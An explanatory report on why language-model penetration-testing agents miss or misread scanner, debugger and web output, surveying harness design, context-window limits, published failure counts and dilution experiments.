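# How language-model hacking agents misread security-tool output

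## What do hacking agents read, and where can the reading go wrong?

A hacking agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer, reads the result and decides what to do next. Researchers and security companies build these agents to find weaknesses in networks, websites and programs before criminals do, but criminals can build them too. The model cannot observe its target directly and relies on text from scanners, web servers, debuggers and command shells. Ordinary software passes this text to the model, often after altering it. If part of the text is missing or the model misinterprets it, the agent continues with a mistaken understanding of the machine it is testing.

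Much of the published work concerns penetration testing, which *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as an authorised simulated attack on a computer system to find its vulnerabilities. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into reconnaissance (gathering information), enumeration (listing services and possible ways in), exploitation (gaining access) and post-exploitation (gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines). A detail from the first scan may become useful only dozens of commands later, so an early misreading can go unnoticed for a long time.

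Researchers often measure agents on capture-the-flag challenges instead of live networks. Each challenge is a practice target containing a secret string, the flag, which the agent must find and submit. Deng and colleagues point out that a challenge has a solution by design, usually along a single path, whereas a real system may have no exploitable weakness at all. A scan that finds nothing in a challenge is therefore strong evidence that the agent has missed something, but the same result on a company's network may be accurate.

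### One turn of the loop

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's commands and controls what text comes back. Anthropic's developer guide *Bash tool* describes the basic cycle: the model issues a command, the developer's harness runs it in a shell and returns the output, and the shell session stays open for the next command.

The model writes its command as text, and harnesses differ in how they extract it. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, compared four agents that search open-source programs for crash-causing bugs. One harness, Cybench, looks for a field marked "Command:" in the model's reply and runs the text after it. OpenCode checks the arguments of each call against a fixed schema and rejects malformed ones before anything runs. EnIGMA adds commands to the ordinary shell for opening files, searching them and starting a debugger. *Can LLMs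 Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) includes a fragment of a trace, the record of an agent's reasoning, commands and observations. The agent's task is to scan a lab network, leaving out a few addresses, and find which machines respond and which ports they have open. The agent writes a one-line command for the port scanner Nmap, and the scanner's report follows.

While the command runs, the harness captures its normal output, its error output (which programs send through a separate channel) and its exit code, a number that programs conventionally set to zero to report success. The tool output is everything the command produced, before the harness changes it. In the documentation for its own version of the interface, Microsoft gives an example request to list files, with a time limit of two minutes and a maximum output length of 4,096. The reply has separate fields for normal output, error output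 and exit code. In its corresponding guide, *Shell*, OpenAI tells developers to return whatever a command printed before it timed out, and to keep the output of failed commands so that the model can work out how to recover. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn against interactive commands, such as those that wait for a password.

Next the harness combines these pieces into one text, and small choices here affect what the agent reads. Anthropic's sample code appends the error output to the normal output without a label. A small open-source harness on Docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, puts error output under its own heading, writes "(no output)" when there is neither kind, and always adds the exit code. An older sample from OpenAI adds a line about the exit code only when the command fails. So when a command succeeds and prints nothing, the Rust harness returns "(no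 output)" and the exit code, while the other two return an empty string.

If the text is long, the harness may shorten it. Anthropic's sample keeps the first 100 lines and adds a notice with the total. The agent in *AutoPentest* (2025) receives all of the shell output if it is no longer than 30,000 characters, and otherwise only the first and last 3,000. Other designs leave some of the work of limiting output to the model. The agent in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) has instructions to keep each output within 30,000 characters and to read large files in pieces. Some systems have a separate component to interpret output, which *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls a perceptor. It uses fixed rules or another model call to convert tool output and error messages into a form the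 planner can use. Wang and colleagues note that if the planner is a language model, the system can omit the perceptor and give the planner the raw text.

The observation is the version of the tool output that reaches the model after these steps. The harness adds it to the context, which is the running text of instructions, reasoning, commands and earlier observations. The model then writes its next command based on that context.

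People used to do much of this by hand. When Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the models of that time in *PENTESTGPT*, they ran the models' proposed commands themselves and fed back the results. As late as January 2025, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Supported Pentesting* (2025) found it awkward to paste scan results into Microsoft's Copilot because a prompt could hold only 40,000 characters. The manual method was slow, but a person copying a scan into a chat window might notice that it stopped halfway. A harness passes on an incomplete scan unless somebody has written a check for it.

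### Tokens and the context window

Models read text in units called tokens. A token covers about four characters of English prose, but often fewer characters of security-tool output. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of screening software packages with language models, reports that "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter string "_0x50e6" takes six because it contains no familiar pattern. Memory addresses, checksums and session identifiers also lack familiar patterns.

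The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in with one request, often between 200,000 and 1,000,000 according to *CASHEWS*. Instructions, history and new observations share this window. Each observation uses tokens again in every later request until the harness removes it. The 200 runs that Lu and Chen studied used 776.6 million tokens over 32,924 requests, or roughly 165 requests and 3.9 million tokens per run.

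*In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined agent runs with recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that tool output took up the largest share of the context and kept growing. According to the paper, tool output is hard to compress because it mixes prose and code, which tolerate heavy compression, with paths and identifiers, where one altered character can make a later command fail.

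### What the tools print

A port is a numbered endpoint at which a program on a machine can accept network connections, and port scanners find out which ones respond. The sample scan in Nmap's *A Quick Port Scanning Tutorial* covers the 1,000 most popular ports of one host. It lists six of them, three open and three closed, and summarizes the rest in one line: "Not shown: 994 filtered ports". The scanner has already condensed its findings before any harness processes them, and ports outside the 1,000 are not included even in that count. The results also depend on where the scan is run from. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics* distinguishes six port states and stresses that they describe how a port appears to Nmap, so the same port may look open from inside the network and filtered from across the Internet. The output for one host is short, but it grows with the number of hosts and with options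 that make the scanner probe each service for its name and version.

Directory enumeration tools, such as dirb and ffuf, request a long list of likely file and folder names from a web server and print the ones that seem to exist. Parameter enumeration does the same with the names of input fields. The amount of output depends largely on the server. If it answers every request with the same page, every guess can look like a hit. Fetching a single page with a program such as curl returns the page's source, including scripts and styling that a browser doesn't display as text. Peng and colleagues name excessively long responses to a single web request as a typical source of clutter in an agent's history.

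Debuggers and related tools show what a program contains and does. The agents in Lu and Chen's study had gdb, which can stop a running program and print its memory and registers; strace, which prints a line for each request the program makes to the operating system; and objdump and radare2, which can turn a compiled program into a listing of machine instructions. Even a modest program yields thousands of lines of output, many of them full of hexadecimal numbers, which take many tokens to represent. System logs grow over time as they record logins, errors and routine jobs one after another, and the entry that matters looks much like those around it.

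Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, assume that each phase of a test adds about 28,000 tokens of tool traffic. A 200,000-token window with 12,000 tokens of fixed instructions has room for fewer than seven phases before the oldest material has to go. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they are plausible for a website crawl plus a scanner's raw report.

### An invented example: 40 hosts, one line

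In an invented example, an agent scans a lab network of 40 hosts, and the scanner prints 2,000 lines, about 50 for each host. At 60 characters a line, the output is about 120,000 characters, or 30,000 tokens at the rate for prose. Nearly all of it describes up-to-date services on their usual ports. Just past the middle, at line 1,012, the entry for the twenty-first host lists an outdated service on an unusual port. That service is the only way into the network.

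The scan would take up 15 per cent of a 200,000-token window, so the harness does not have to shorten it at this point, but doing so could save money. If the scan arrived at the start of a run of 165 requests and stayed in the context throughout, it would account for almost five million tokens, more than Lu and Chen's average run used altogether. Providers may charge less for text they have already processed, which would make the saving smaller but not eliminate it.

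### Missing or misread

Suppose the agent now concludes that the lab network has no weak point. Its trace shows a scan, sensible-looking reasoning and a wrong answer. Line 1,012 may never have reached the model, in which case the reasoning may have been sound given the text it had. Or the model may have received the line but overlooked it, or mistaken the outdated service for a current one. Peng and colleagues write that an overlong history can force the removal of critical information, and that models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text that fits into the window.

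The two failures need different fixes. Raising an output limit can restore a missing line, but it won't help if the model received the line and didn't use it. It may even make that failure worse by surrounding the line with more text.

In principle, an analyst can tell whether the model misread a fact or never received it by searching the observation for the decisive string. If the string is there, the model misread it. If it is missing, either the scanner failed to print it or the harness removed it. The analyst cannot tell which unless the harness kept a full copy of the tool output, because the trace may contain only the observation. Running the scan again only partly helps, since the network may respond differently the second time.

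Tool output can also drop out of the model's context before the agent makes a decision that depends on it. Noumi and colleagues recount a scan in which their agent's final report summarised findings that did not match the evidence it had recorded three phases earlier and described files it had never opened. No error had occurred, but the early evidence was no longer in the context, and they observe that forgotten material looks the same to the model as material that never existed. The search for the decisive string therefore has to cover the context as it stood when the agent made its decision, because a string observed an hour earlier may no longer have been there.

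Facts can also be missing from a tool's output before the harness shortens it. Noumi and colleagues describe web scanners that run while logged out without reporting it. The traffic looks normal and the scan completes, but the results omit every page behind the login, so they are misleading even if the harness passes them on in full.

The clearest cases of misreading involve flags. Peng and colleagues found that some agents mistook base64 strings (data written out as letters, digits and a few symbols) or similar-looking text for the real flag, and some runs ended immediately. In these cases, the model received the text but misinterpreted it.

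An agent can miss or misread line 1,012 of the invented scan for five reasons. The first is silence, where the scanner stalls before it reaches the twenty-first host and nothing in the output marks the gap. The second is encoding and format, where colour codes, a damaged character set or an unfamiliar layout make the line unreadable or make it look like something else. The third is cutting, where the harness keeps the beginning of the text, or both ends, and discards the middle. The fourth is condensation, where a summariser (a model call that replaces the output with a shorter text) reports 40 hosts with ordinary services and leaves out the exception. The fifth is volume, where all 2,000 lines arrive intact but the model misses the one that matters.

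## How often does misread tool output make agents fail?

Researchers have studied this by collecting traces of failed runs and assigning causes to the failures. Three studies of penetration testing have a category close to misread output, which accounts for 14, 9 and 16 per cent of what they counted. Each also has a larger category for lost context, meaning earlier findings that the agent no longer had or no longer used. The three percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading, and none distinguishes output that the model misread from output that never reached it.

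### Counts from 2023 to early 2026

The oldest count, from *PENTESTGPT* (2023), is now out of date. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, whose solutions they had divided into 182 sub-tasks. GPT-4's context window held at most 32,000 tokens, so the invented scan of 40 hosts would have almost filled it. The professional testers who ran the commands were told not to correct them or comment on the results.

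The team then listed the top causes of failure across 195 trials. The list has 285 entries, so some trials must have had more than one cause. Lost session context was the most common, with 74 entries, followed by false commands with 55. False interpretation of scanner output had 40 entries, or 14 per cent of the total (13 for GPT-3.5, 9 for GPT-4 and 18 for Bard). Misread source code was a separate category with 37 entries. A web page's source is also tool output when an agent fetches it with a command, and counting both categories would raise the share to 27 per cent.

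The same study contains more favourable evidence about how well the models read tool output. Each model completed 9 of the 12 port-scanning sub-tasks, which involved setting up the scan, understanding the report and choosing what to do next. The models did worse at exploring websites, completing between 4 and 8 of 18 sub-tasks. The published counts don't break down the 40 false readings by tool, so it is unclear whether websites were the main source.

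*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, January 2025) reports 220 runs with two open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion). Each model attempted a set of basic network-security tasks five times. The team classified 203 failures by phase and cause, and attributed 18 of them (9 per cent) to false interpretation of output. For the smaller model, these made up 3 of 28 failures in reconnaissance, 2 of 27 in scanning and 4 of 45 in exploitation. For the larger model, the figures were 4 of 43, 3 of 27 and 2 of 33. Recoding a single failure would change a phase's share by two to four percentage points, so the differences between phases mean little. The causes listed for the larger model's exploitation failures add up to 32, not 33.

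Lost session context accounted for 86 of the 203 failures, or 42 per cent. Kong and colleagues' category covers models that misunderstood the user's opening description of the task, models that forgot machines they had already scanned, and contexts overloaded by very long command results. The last is a problem with tool output, but it is not part of the 9 per cent.

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three agents built from several components. They sorted failures into three classes and estimated the causes within each. In the class they call tool and task coverage gaps, they attributed 50 per cent of failures to context-window limits, specifically information buried in long prompts. They attributed the rest to a tendency always to give an answer (30 per cent), a lack of checks on the running environment (12 per cent)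 and gaps in knowledge (8 per cent).

That half is a share of one class of failures, not of all failures, and the breakdown gives percentages without counts. "Tool misinterpretation" appears in a different class, alongside syntax errors and failed commands, and has no separate figure. The boundaries between the classes are also loose. Huang and colleagues describe models that examined intercepted network traffic and consistently failed to recognise a login prompt, even though the username and password were in plain text. This is clearly a misreading, but they discuss it with the coverage gaps.

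Deng and colleagues published a more careful count in February 2026. They sampled 200 traces of unsuccessful attempts, 40 from each of five systems, in proportion from three benchmarks: 104 web challenges, 13 practice machines and a Windows network of five hosts. Two researchers coded the traces independently, developing the categories as they read, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The category "output parsing / knowledge gap" accounted for 16 per cent of the traces (about 32), and context forgetting for 18 per cent (about 36).

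The first category combines agents that could not make sense of a tool's output with agents that did not know enough, and neither group has a separate figure. Deng and colleagues class this category as a capability gap, which they identify by looking for an agent that reasons correctly about the attack but fails to carry it out. An agent that misreads a scan and targets the wrong service does not fit that description, because its reasoning is already wrong. Its trace would look more like "premature commitment", in which an agent pursues one path without enough reconnaissance. That category accounts for another 16 per cent, and some of those traces may have begun with a misreading.

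### The survey by Peng and colleagues

The largest collection of traces comes from a survey that Peng and colleagues published in April 2026. From the open-source frameworks for automated penetration testing available by 1 January 2026, they chose 13 that had distinct designs and could complete a test from start to finish. They added two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, as baselines, each with a short prompt and basic tools. All 15 systems used the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, in the main experiment, so differences in their scores come mostly from the software around the model.

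The test used 22 of the 104 web challenges in a set by the security company XBOW: nine easy, nine medium and four hard. XBOW had commissioned original challenges and kept them confidential until their release, so models were less likely to have memorised the answers. Each system attempted every challenge twice, each time with an empty history and a freshly restored target, which produced 660 logs. Further experiments removed the frameworks' knowledge bases, varied the number of tools or substituted other models, and brought the total to more than 1,500. More than 15 people, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, read the logs over four months.

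A successful run earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. The best framework scored 88, the worst 18, and the baselines 72 and 69. The survey is therefore strong evidence about how design affects results, at least for web challenges and for one model. It does not tally the causes of failure across all the logs. Peng and colleagues call poor memory management the primary reason many frameworks failed, but they give no number. They did count two things that relate to misreading.

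In one challenge, the target ran an outdated version of the Apache web server with a publicly known vulnerability. In 5 of 30 runs, the agent obtained the correct version number but didn't connect it with the vulnerability and tried other attacks. The sample is small and comes from a single challenge, but it avoids a weakness of the broader counts because the decisive text was in the log every time. It still doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the version number or didn't know what it implied. In another 17 runs, the agent identified the vulnerability but could not exploit it.

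The other count is of false flags, the mistaken strings described earlier. The survey lists them in 28 of 286 possible combinations of framework and challenge, or about 10 per cent. Nine of the 28 involved one framework, CHYing. Some were not misreadings by a model, because the framework's own pattern-matching code picked up a placeholder that the model had written. The survey's detailed list includes six frameworks that produced false flags, but its introduction gives eight. The two would agree if the introduction also counted CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, which produced false flags only after the researchers had replaced DeepSeek with another model.

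### Trace analyses from later in 2026

More recent studies have examined more failures, but they tend to record how a run ended rather than why. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs against one target, 100 for each of four models. Of the 173 runs that did not succeed, 73 ended because the model declared the attack complete before it had exploited every service. In some of those runs, the model may have mistaken a failed attempt for a success, but the paper would put a run in the same category if the model had just stopped early.

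*Reveree* (2026) analyses 852 failed runs by agents that try to work out what a compiled program does. Half ended when the budget ran out, 25 per cent when the agent gave up and 19 per cent when it reached a limit on planning rounds. Tool errors ended only 4 per cent. But from how far the agents had got, the researchers concluded that the bottleneck was comprehension. The agents had recovered the program's general structure but could not understand the details they needed. Difficulty with reading may therefore explain why many of the runs exhausted their budgets.

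*MazeRunner* (2026) sorts the failures of penetration-testing frameworks into five classes, none of which covers misread output. Acting on a misidentified target despite having enough evidence falls under "planning error", and losing track of a password or an open port falls under "clue forgetting". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a wider review, draws on 27 papers about language-model agents of all kinds to define six groups of failures. One covers decline as context accumulates, but none covers misread observations.

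Outside security research, *AgentAtlas* (2026) provides a suitable category, "observation failure", which it defines as a misreading of tool output, the state of a screen or other outside evidence. It labels the kind of mistake separately from its effect, so an annotator can record both that an agent misread something and that it gave a wrong answer as a result. None of the counts of hacking agents below uses this scheme.

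| Study | Material | Nearest figure for misread output | Lost or buried context | What one label describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (2023) | 195 trials, three models, with people running the commands | 40 of 285 causes (14%), scanner output only | 74 of 285 causes (26%) | One of possibly several causes of a failed trial |
| Kong and colleagues (January 2025) | 220 runs, two open models | 18 of 203 failures (9%) | 86 of 203 failures (42%) | The cause of a failure |
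| Huang and colleagues (September 2025) | Six models and agents on practice machines | No separate figure | 50% of one failure class out of three | An underlying cause within a class |
| Deng and colleagues (February 2026) | 200 failed traces from five systems | 16%, combined with gaps in knowledge | 18% | The failure mode of a trace |
| Peng and colleagues (April 2026), outdated server | 30 runs on one challenge | 5 of 30 runs (17%) did not act on a version number they had obtained | No count | The stage a run reached |
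| Peng and colleagues (April 2026), false flags | 13 frameworks, 22 challenges | 28 of 286 combinations (10%), including errors by the framework's code | No count | A challenge on which a framework produced a false flag |
| *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (May 2026) | 400 runs, four models | No category | No category | How a run ended |
| *Reveree* (September 2026) | 852 failed runs | No category | No category | How a run ended |

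### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Suppose the agent in the invented 40-host scan receives line 1,012 but mistakes the outdated service for a current one. It then guesses passwords on a different machine until its budget runs out. Someone classifying this failure with the categories in *VulnBot* could call it a false interpretation of output if they traced it back to the scan. It would probably be premature commitment under the 2026 scheme of Deng and colleagues, a planning error in *MazeRunner* and an exhausted budget in *Reveree*. All four labels would be reasonable, but they could apply equally well if the harness had removed line 1,012 before the model saw the scan.

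Studies also differ in how many labels they allow. The 40 false readings in *PENTESTGPT* are 14 per cent of the listed causes, but they may have affected up to 21 per cent of the trials if no trial had more than one. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating general agents, allows several categories for each failed run and reports each category's share of all the labels. *Aegis* (2025), which examined 142 failed traces of general agents, labels only the first sub-task that went wrong, to get closer to the root cause. For the invented agent, this rule would label the scan, not the password guessing an hour later. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) labels individual tasks and the whole run separately, because a fault in one task may not be the main reason the run failed.

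The result also depends on the mix of tasks. In the 200 traces from February 2026, capability gaps, the group that includes output parsing, made up 68 per cent of failures on web challenges, which usually took one to three steps. On the Windows network, where a successful attack took five to ten steps, capability gaps made up about 21 per cent. A sample with more web challenges would probably have given output parsing a larger share, even with the same agents and models.

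Coders can also mistake one kind of failure for another. In the 400-run study, researchers first reported that Claude had refused to continue in some runs. They later found that the provider's overloaded servers had returned errors, and they reclassified those runs. In the final data, server errors account for all 39 of Claude's unsuccessful runs. A misreading is harder to recognise than a refusal because nothing in the trace marks it, so the coder has to compare the agent's conclusion with the text it was given.

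That comparison takes time because one session can produce tens or hundreds of thousands of log lines, in formats that differ between frameworks, as Peng and colleagues report. They found that language models could summarise short stretches of a log but could not reliably identify the root cause of a failure in a very long one. Some researchers still use models to label failures. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used a model to assign one main cause to each failed attempt to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People checked a sample of the labels and confirmed 80.5 per cent of them. This is respectable for common causes, but if roughly one label in five is wrong, a category that holds only 9 per cent of the labels could be badly over- or undercounted.

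Finally, most of these studies code only failed runs, although agents also make mistakes in runs that succeed. In *Cyber-Agent-Flow*, Acosta, Nazim and colleagues (2026) describe a successful test in which the agent repeated scans whose earlier results were still valid and retried attacks without using information from the earlier failures. They warn that one run is not statistically representative, but it illustrates why failed runs should be compared with successful ones. If agents misread output just as often when they succeed, a misreading found in a failed run may not have caused the failure.

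Coding agents fail more often on longer runs, but this doesn't show that accumulating text causes the failures, because hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção, whose work *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites, examined 9,374 runs and found that longer runs failed less often once they took task difficulty into account. Difficulty could also explain the large lost-context categories in the hacking studies, none of which adjusted for it in the figures in the table.

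### Do better models misread less?

The share of failures caused by misread output can rise even when misreading causes fewer failures, because the share also depends on how many runs fail for other reasons. Suppose a model fails in 60 of 100 runs, nine of them because of misread output, and its successor fails in 20 of 100, five of them for that reason. Failures caused by misreading have fallen from nine to five per 100 runs, but their share of all failures has risen from 15 to 25 per cent.

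In the older studies, misread output accounted for about the same share of failures in weaker and stronger models. False readings of scanner output made up 12 per cent of the listed causes for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks and GPT-3.5 only 42. In *VulnBot*, false interpretations accounted for nine of the smaller Llama model's 100 failures and nine of the larger model's 103. The Llama comparison is weak evidence about progress, since the larger model did not fail less often.

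*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) compares newer models on capture-the-flag challenges. A judge model assigned one or more of 21 reasons for failure to each unsolved challenge. Claude 4 Sonnet had the fewest failures and Llama 4 Maverick the most. Models with higher pass rates generally had fewer recorded reasons for failure, partly because only unsolved challenges were assigned reasons. The most common reason overall was a gap in knowledge, followed by failure to develop a working exploit and insufficient reconnaissance.

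The substitution experiments by Peng and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they changed the model but not the framework. On the challenge with the outdated Apache server, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more consistently than DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to better knowledge of vulnerabilities, so the result is not clear evidence that these models read tool output better.

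Stronger models still produced false flags. On one challenge, the home page contained a decodable string that resembled a flag. CTFSOLVER, the highest-scoring framework, produced a false flag there with Claude Opus 4.6, as did XBow-Competition with GPT-5.2. Neither framework appears in the list of false flags for DeepSeek. Two cases are too few to suggest that stronger models are more prone to this error, and newer versions have since replaced both models. But these cases show that an agent can become much better at hacking and still accept the wrong string as proof that it has finished.

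## What happens when a tool returns more text than the model can use?

Too much text can cause two problems for an agent, overflow and dilution. Overflow happens when a single result is larger than the context window, so the model cannot process the next request and the run stops. Dilution happens when the result fits but the model misses the line that matters. Dilution is harder to spot in a trace than overflow because it doesn't end the run.

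### Overflow: challenge 088

Peng and colleagues describe a case of overflow in challenge 088, one of the hard challenges in their survey. The CTFSOLVER framework's agent tried values for one parameter on an administration page using a fuzzing tool, which sends many variations of an input to a program. The tool's output, most of it redundant, was by itself longer than the model's maximum context, and the session crashed at that turn.

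CTFSOLVER has no mechanism for compressing its history and rarely needs one. It divides a challenge among several agents that work in parallel, each with a narrow task and a limit of 30 rounds, so their contexts usually stay short. A context can still overflow, because the limit doesn't cap how much text one round can return, but Peng and colleagues saw an overflow only in the logs of challenge 088.

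Compressing the context afterwards could not have saved the run. Suppose a model has a 200,000-token window and the history takes up 120,000. The harness could fit a new result of 100,000 tokens by condensing the history. But a result of 250,000 tokens won't fit even if the harness deletes the whole history. A summariser that uses the same model can't read the result in one request either. The harness could split the result and summarise each part, but only if somebody had written code for this. Peng and colleagues conclude that frameworks must restrict the size of a tool's output before they call the tool. Truncation is the simplest way to do this, though it can remove the decisive line.

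Larger context windows make overflow less common but don't prevent it. At 750 tokens per host, as in the invented scan, a 200,000-token window would hold about 266 hosts and a million-token window about 1,333. With one short command, an agent can start a fuzzing tool that prints 100 tokens for each of 10,000 guesses, and that output alone would fill the million-token window.

### When the text fits but the model misses the line

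*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early work on dilution, tested how well GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and other models of that period found information at different positions in long inputs. According to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy was highest when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end, and more than 30 per cent lower when it was in the middle. Those models are now obsolete, and later measurements don't always show the same pattern.

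Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models released by mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, but it published its experiment code. In the main experiment, the researchers hid one sentence in a text made up of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. The models did worse as the surrounding text grew, even though the sentence and the question stayed the same. The researchers also tried 11 positions for the sentence and found no notable difference.

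Position did matter in another of Chroma's tests, in which models had to copy one word repeated up to 10,000 times with a single different word inserted. Models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning, especially in long inputs. A scan report with 2,000 similar lines and one exception is more like this text than like a collection of essays. However, an agent has to notice the exception rather than copy the report, so neither test directly shows how likely a model is to find line 1,012.

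Accuracy also fell faster as the input grew when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. This is a problem for hacking agents, which often don't know what they are looking for. An instruction to find a way into a network shares few words with a line that gives a port, a service name and a version number, and the model must also know that the version is outdated. Tests in which the question nearly repeats the answer probably overstate how well an agent reads a scan.

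In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations, giving them either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every family of models did better with the short versions. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. This would be a relatively safe way for an agent to fail, since an agent that reports finding nothing can search again.

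Studies from 2026 have found similar declines in other models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss on the longer inputs was 10.4 percentage points. Three Llama models lost more than 25 points, and one other model lost nothing. Most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent.

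The decline can also be sudden. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that open Qwen models' F1 scores on a reading task fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 once the input passed a threshold length within their 128,000-token context window. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how complete and how accurate an answer is.

Some of the newest figures come from GraphWalks, a test in which the model traces connections from a starting point through a network whose points are named with hexadecimal strings. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. The hexadecimal strings make the input more like debugger output than the input in most other tests. But as Chroma points out, the network grows with the input, so the longer version is also a harder problem.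 The scores therefore can't show how much of the decline is due to length.

### Length or look-alikes?

A model reads its context through a mechanism called attention, which gives each token a weight, with all the weights adding up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the relevant text as

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + the sum of exp(t) over all other text)

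where s is the relevance score of that text and t is the score of each other piece. Suppose that exp(s) is 1,000 and that each of 30,000 irrelevant tokens contributes 0.01. Together they add 300, and the relevant text keeps a weight of 0.77. Two near-copies contributing 1,000 each would reduce the weight to 0.30. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few similar lines could do more harm than thousands of dissimilar ones.

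Liu tested this on five open models with at most three billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. The rest was either neutral filler, such as random words, or statements of the same form with codes for a river and 50 other things. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 per cent of the questions correctly with neutral filler, even at 32,000 tokens, but between 11 and 21 per cent with statements of the same form at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

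Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a second code for the same thing. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97 to 100 per cent accurate without any such statement and 25 to 52 per cent accurate with at least one. Statements about other things made little difference. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance stayed steady until the attention weight on the relevant statement fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. Liu did not alter the attention weights directly, so the experiment shows that they predict failure but not that they cause it.

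This suggests that the entries for the other 39 hosts in the invented scan would do little harm, because they describe different machines, even though they have the same form as the decisive entry. A second, conflicting report on the twenty-first host would be more dangerous. An agent can easily create one by scanning the host again after a firewall rule changes and leaving both reports in its context.

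This comparison may not hold for current hacking agents, because Liu's models are far smaller and each question named exactly what the model had to look up. Chroma's results for larger models partly agree with Liu's. Adding one sentence that resembled the answer lowered performance, adding four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. But performance also fell with length when the researchers added no such sentences. Some filler was harmful in Liu's experiments too. Padding a multiple-choice knowledge test with blank space to 4,096 tokens reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59 to 36 per cent.

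### A test with penetration-testing output

Deng and colleagues measured dilution with text from real penetration tests. They wrote 50 tasks based on a Windows practice network, each with one clearly correct response, such as finding a password in a tool's output and trying to log in with it. They then added tool output and session histories from earlier runs until these filled between 10 and 90 per cent of the model's context window.

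Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent until the context window was 40 per cent full. It then fell to 78 per cent at 60 per cent full and 61 per cent at 80 per cent full. In 42 per cent of the failures beyond the 40 per cent mark, the model ignored relevant information from earlier in the context. In another 31 per cent it invented tool output, and in the remaining 27 per cent it issued a plausible but wrong command.

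The 40 per cent threshold comes from tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. It is also unclear whether the amount of text matters or the share of the context window it fills, because the same percentage is about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What it costs to keep a result

The harness sends the whole context with every request, so a result of s tokens that arrives at turn k of an n-turn run adds s × (n − k) input tokens in total. A 20,000-token result that arrives at turn 5 of 60 adds 20,000 × 55, or 1.1 million tokens, while the same result at turn 50 would add only 200,000. Reconnaissance comes first and often produces long output, so keeping its results in context tends to use the most tokens.

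The total number of input tokens in a run grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens and the harness removes nothing, resending that text takes about 3.5 million input tokens over 60 turns and about 14.3 million over 120. Fixed text adds to this total. Peng and colleagues found that the tool descriptions in one framework, SickHackShark, took up about 7,000 tokens and could be sent with every request, which would come to 420,000 tokens over 60 turns. The same framework wrote long reports to files and repeatedly read them back into its context.

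Caching can reduce the price. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a request and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20,000-token result would cost the full price once and a tenth of it 54 times, or as much as 128,000 full-price tokens instead of 1.1 million. But caching doesn't free space in the window or help the model find a line, because the context still contains the same text.

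Caching also makes removing old output less attractive. If the harness deletes a result from the middle of the context, the provider has to reprocess everything after it. With 40,000 tokens after the deleted result, this would cost an extra 36,000 full-price tokens. The deletion would save the equivalent of 2,000 full-price tokens per request, so recovering the cost would take 18 requests. Near the end of a run, it may be cheaper to keep a useless result, even though the model has more text to search through.

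### Do larger windows solve the problem?

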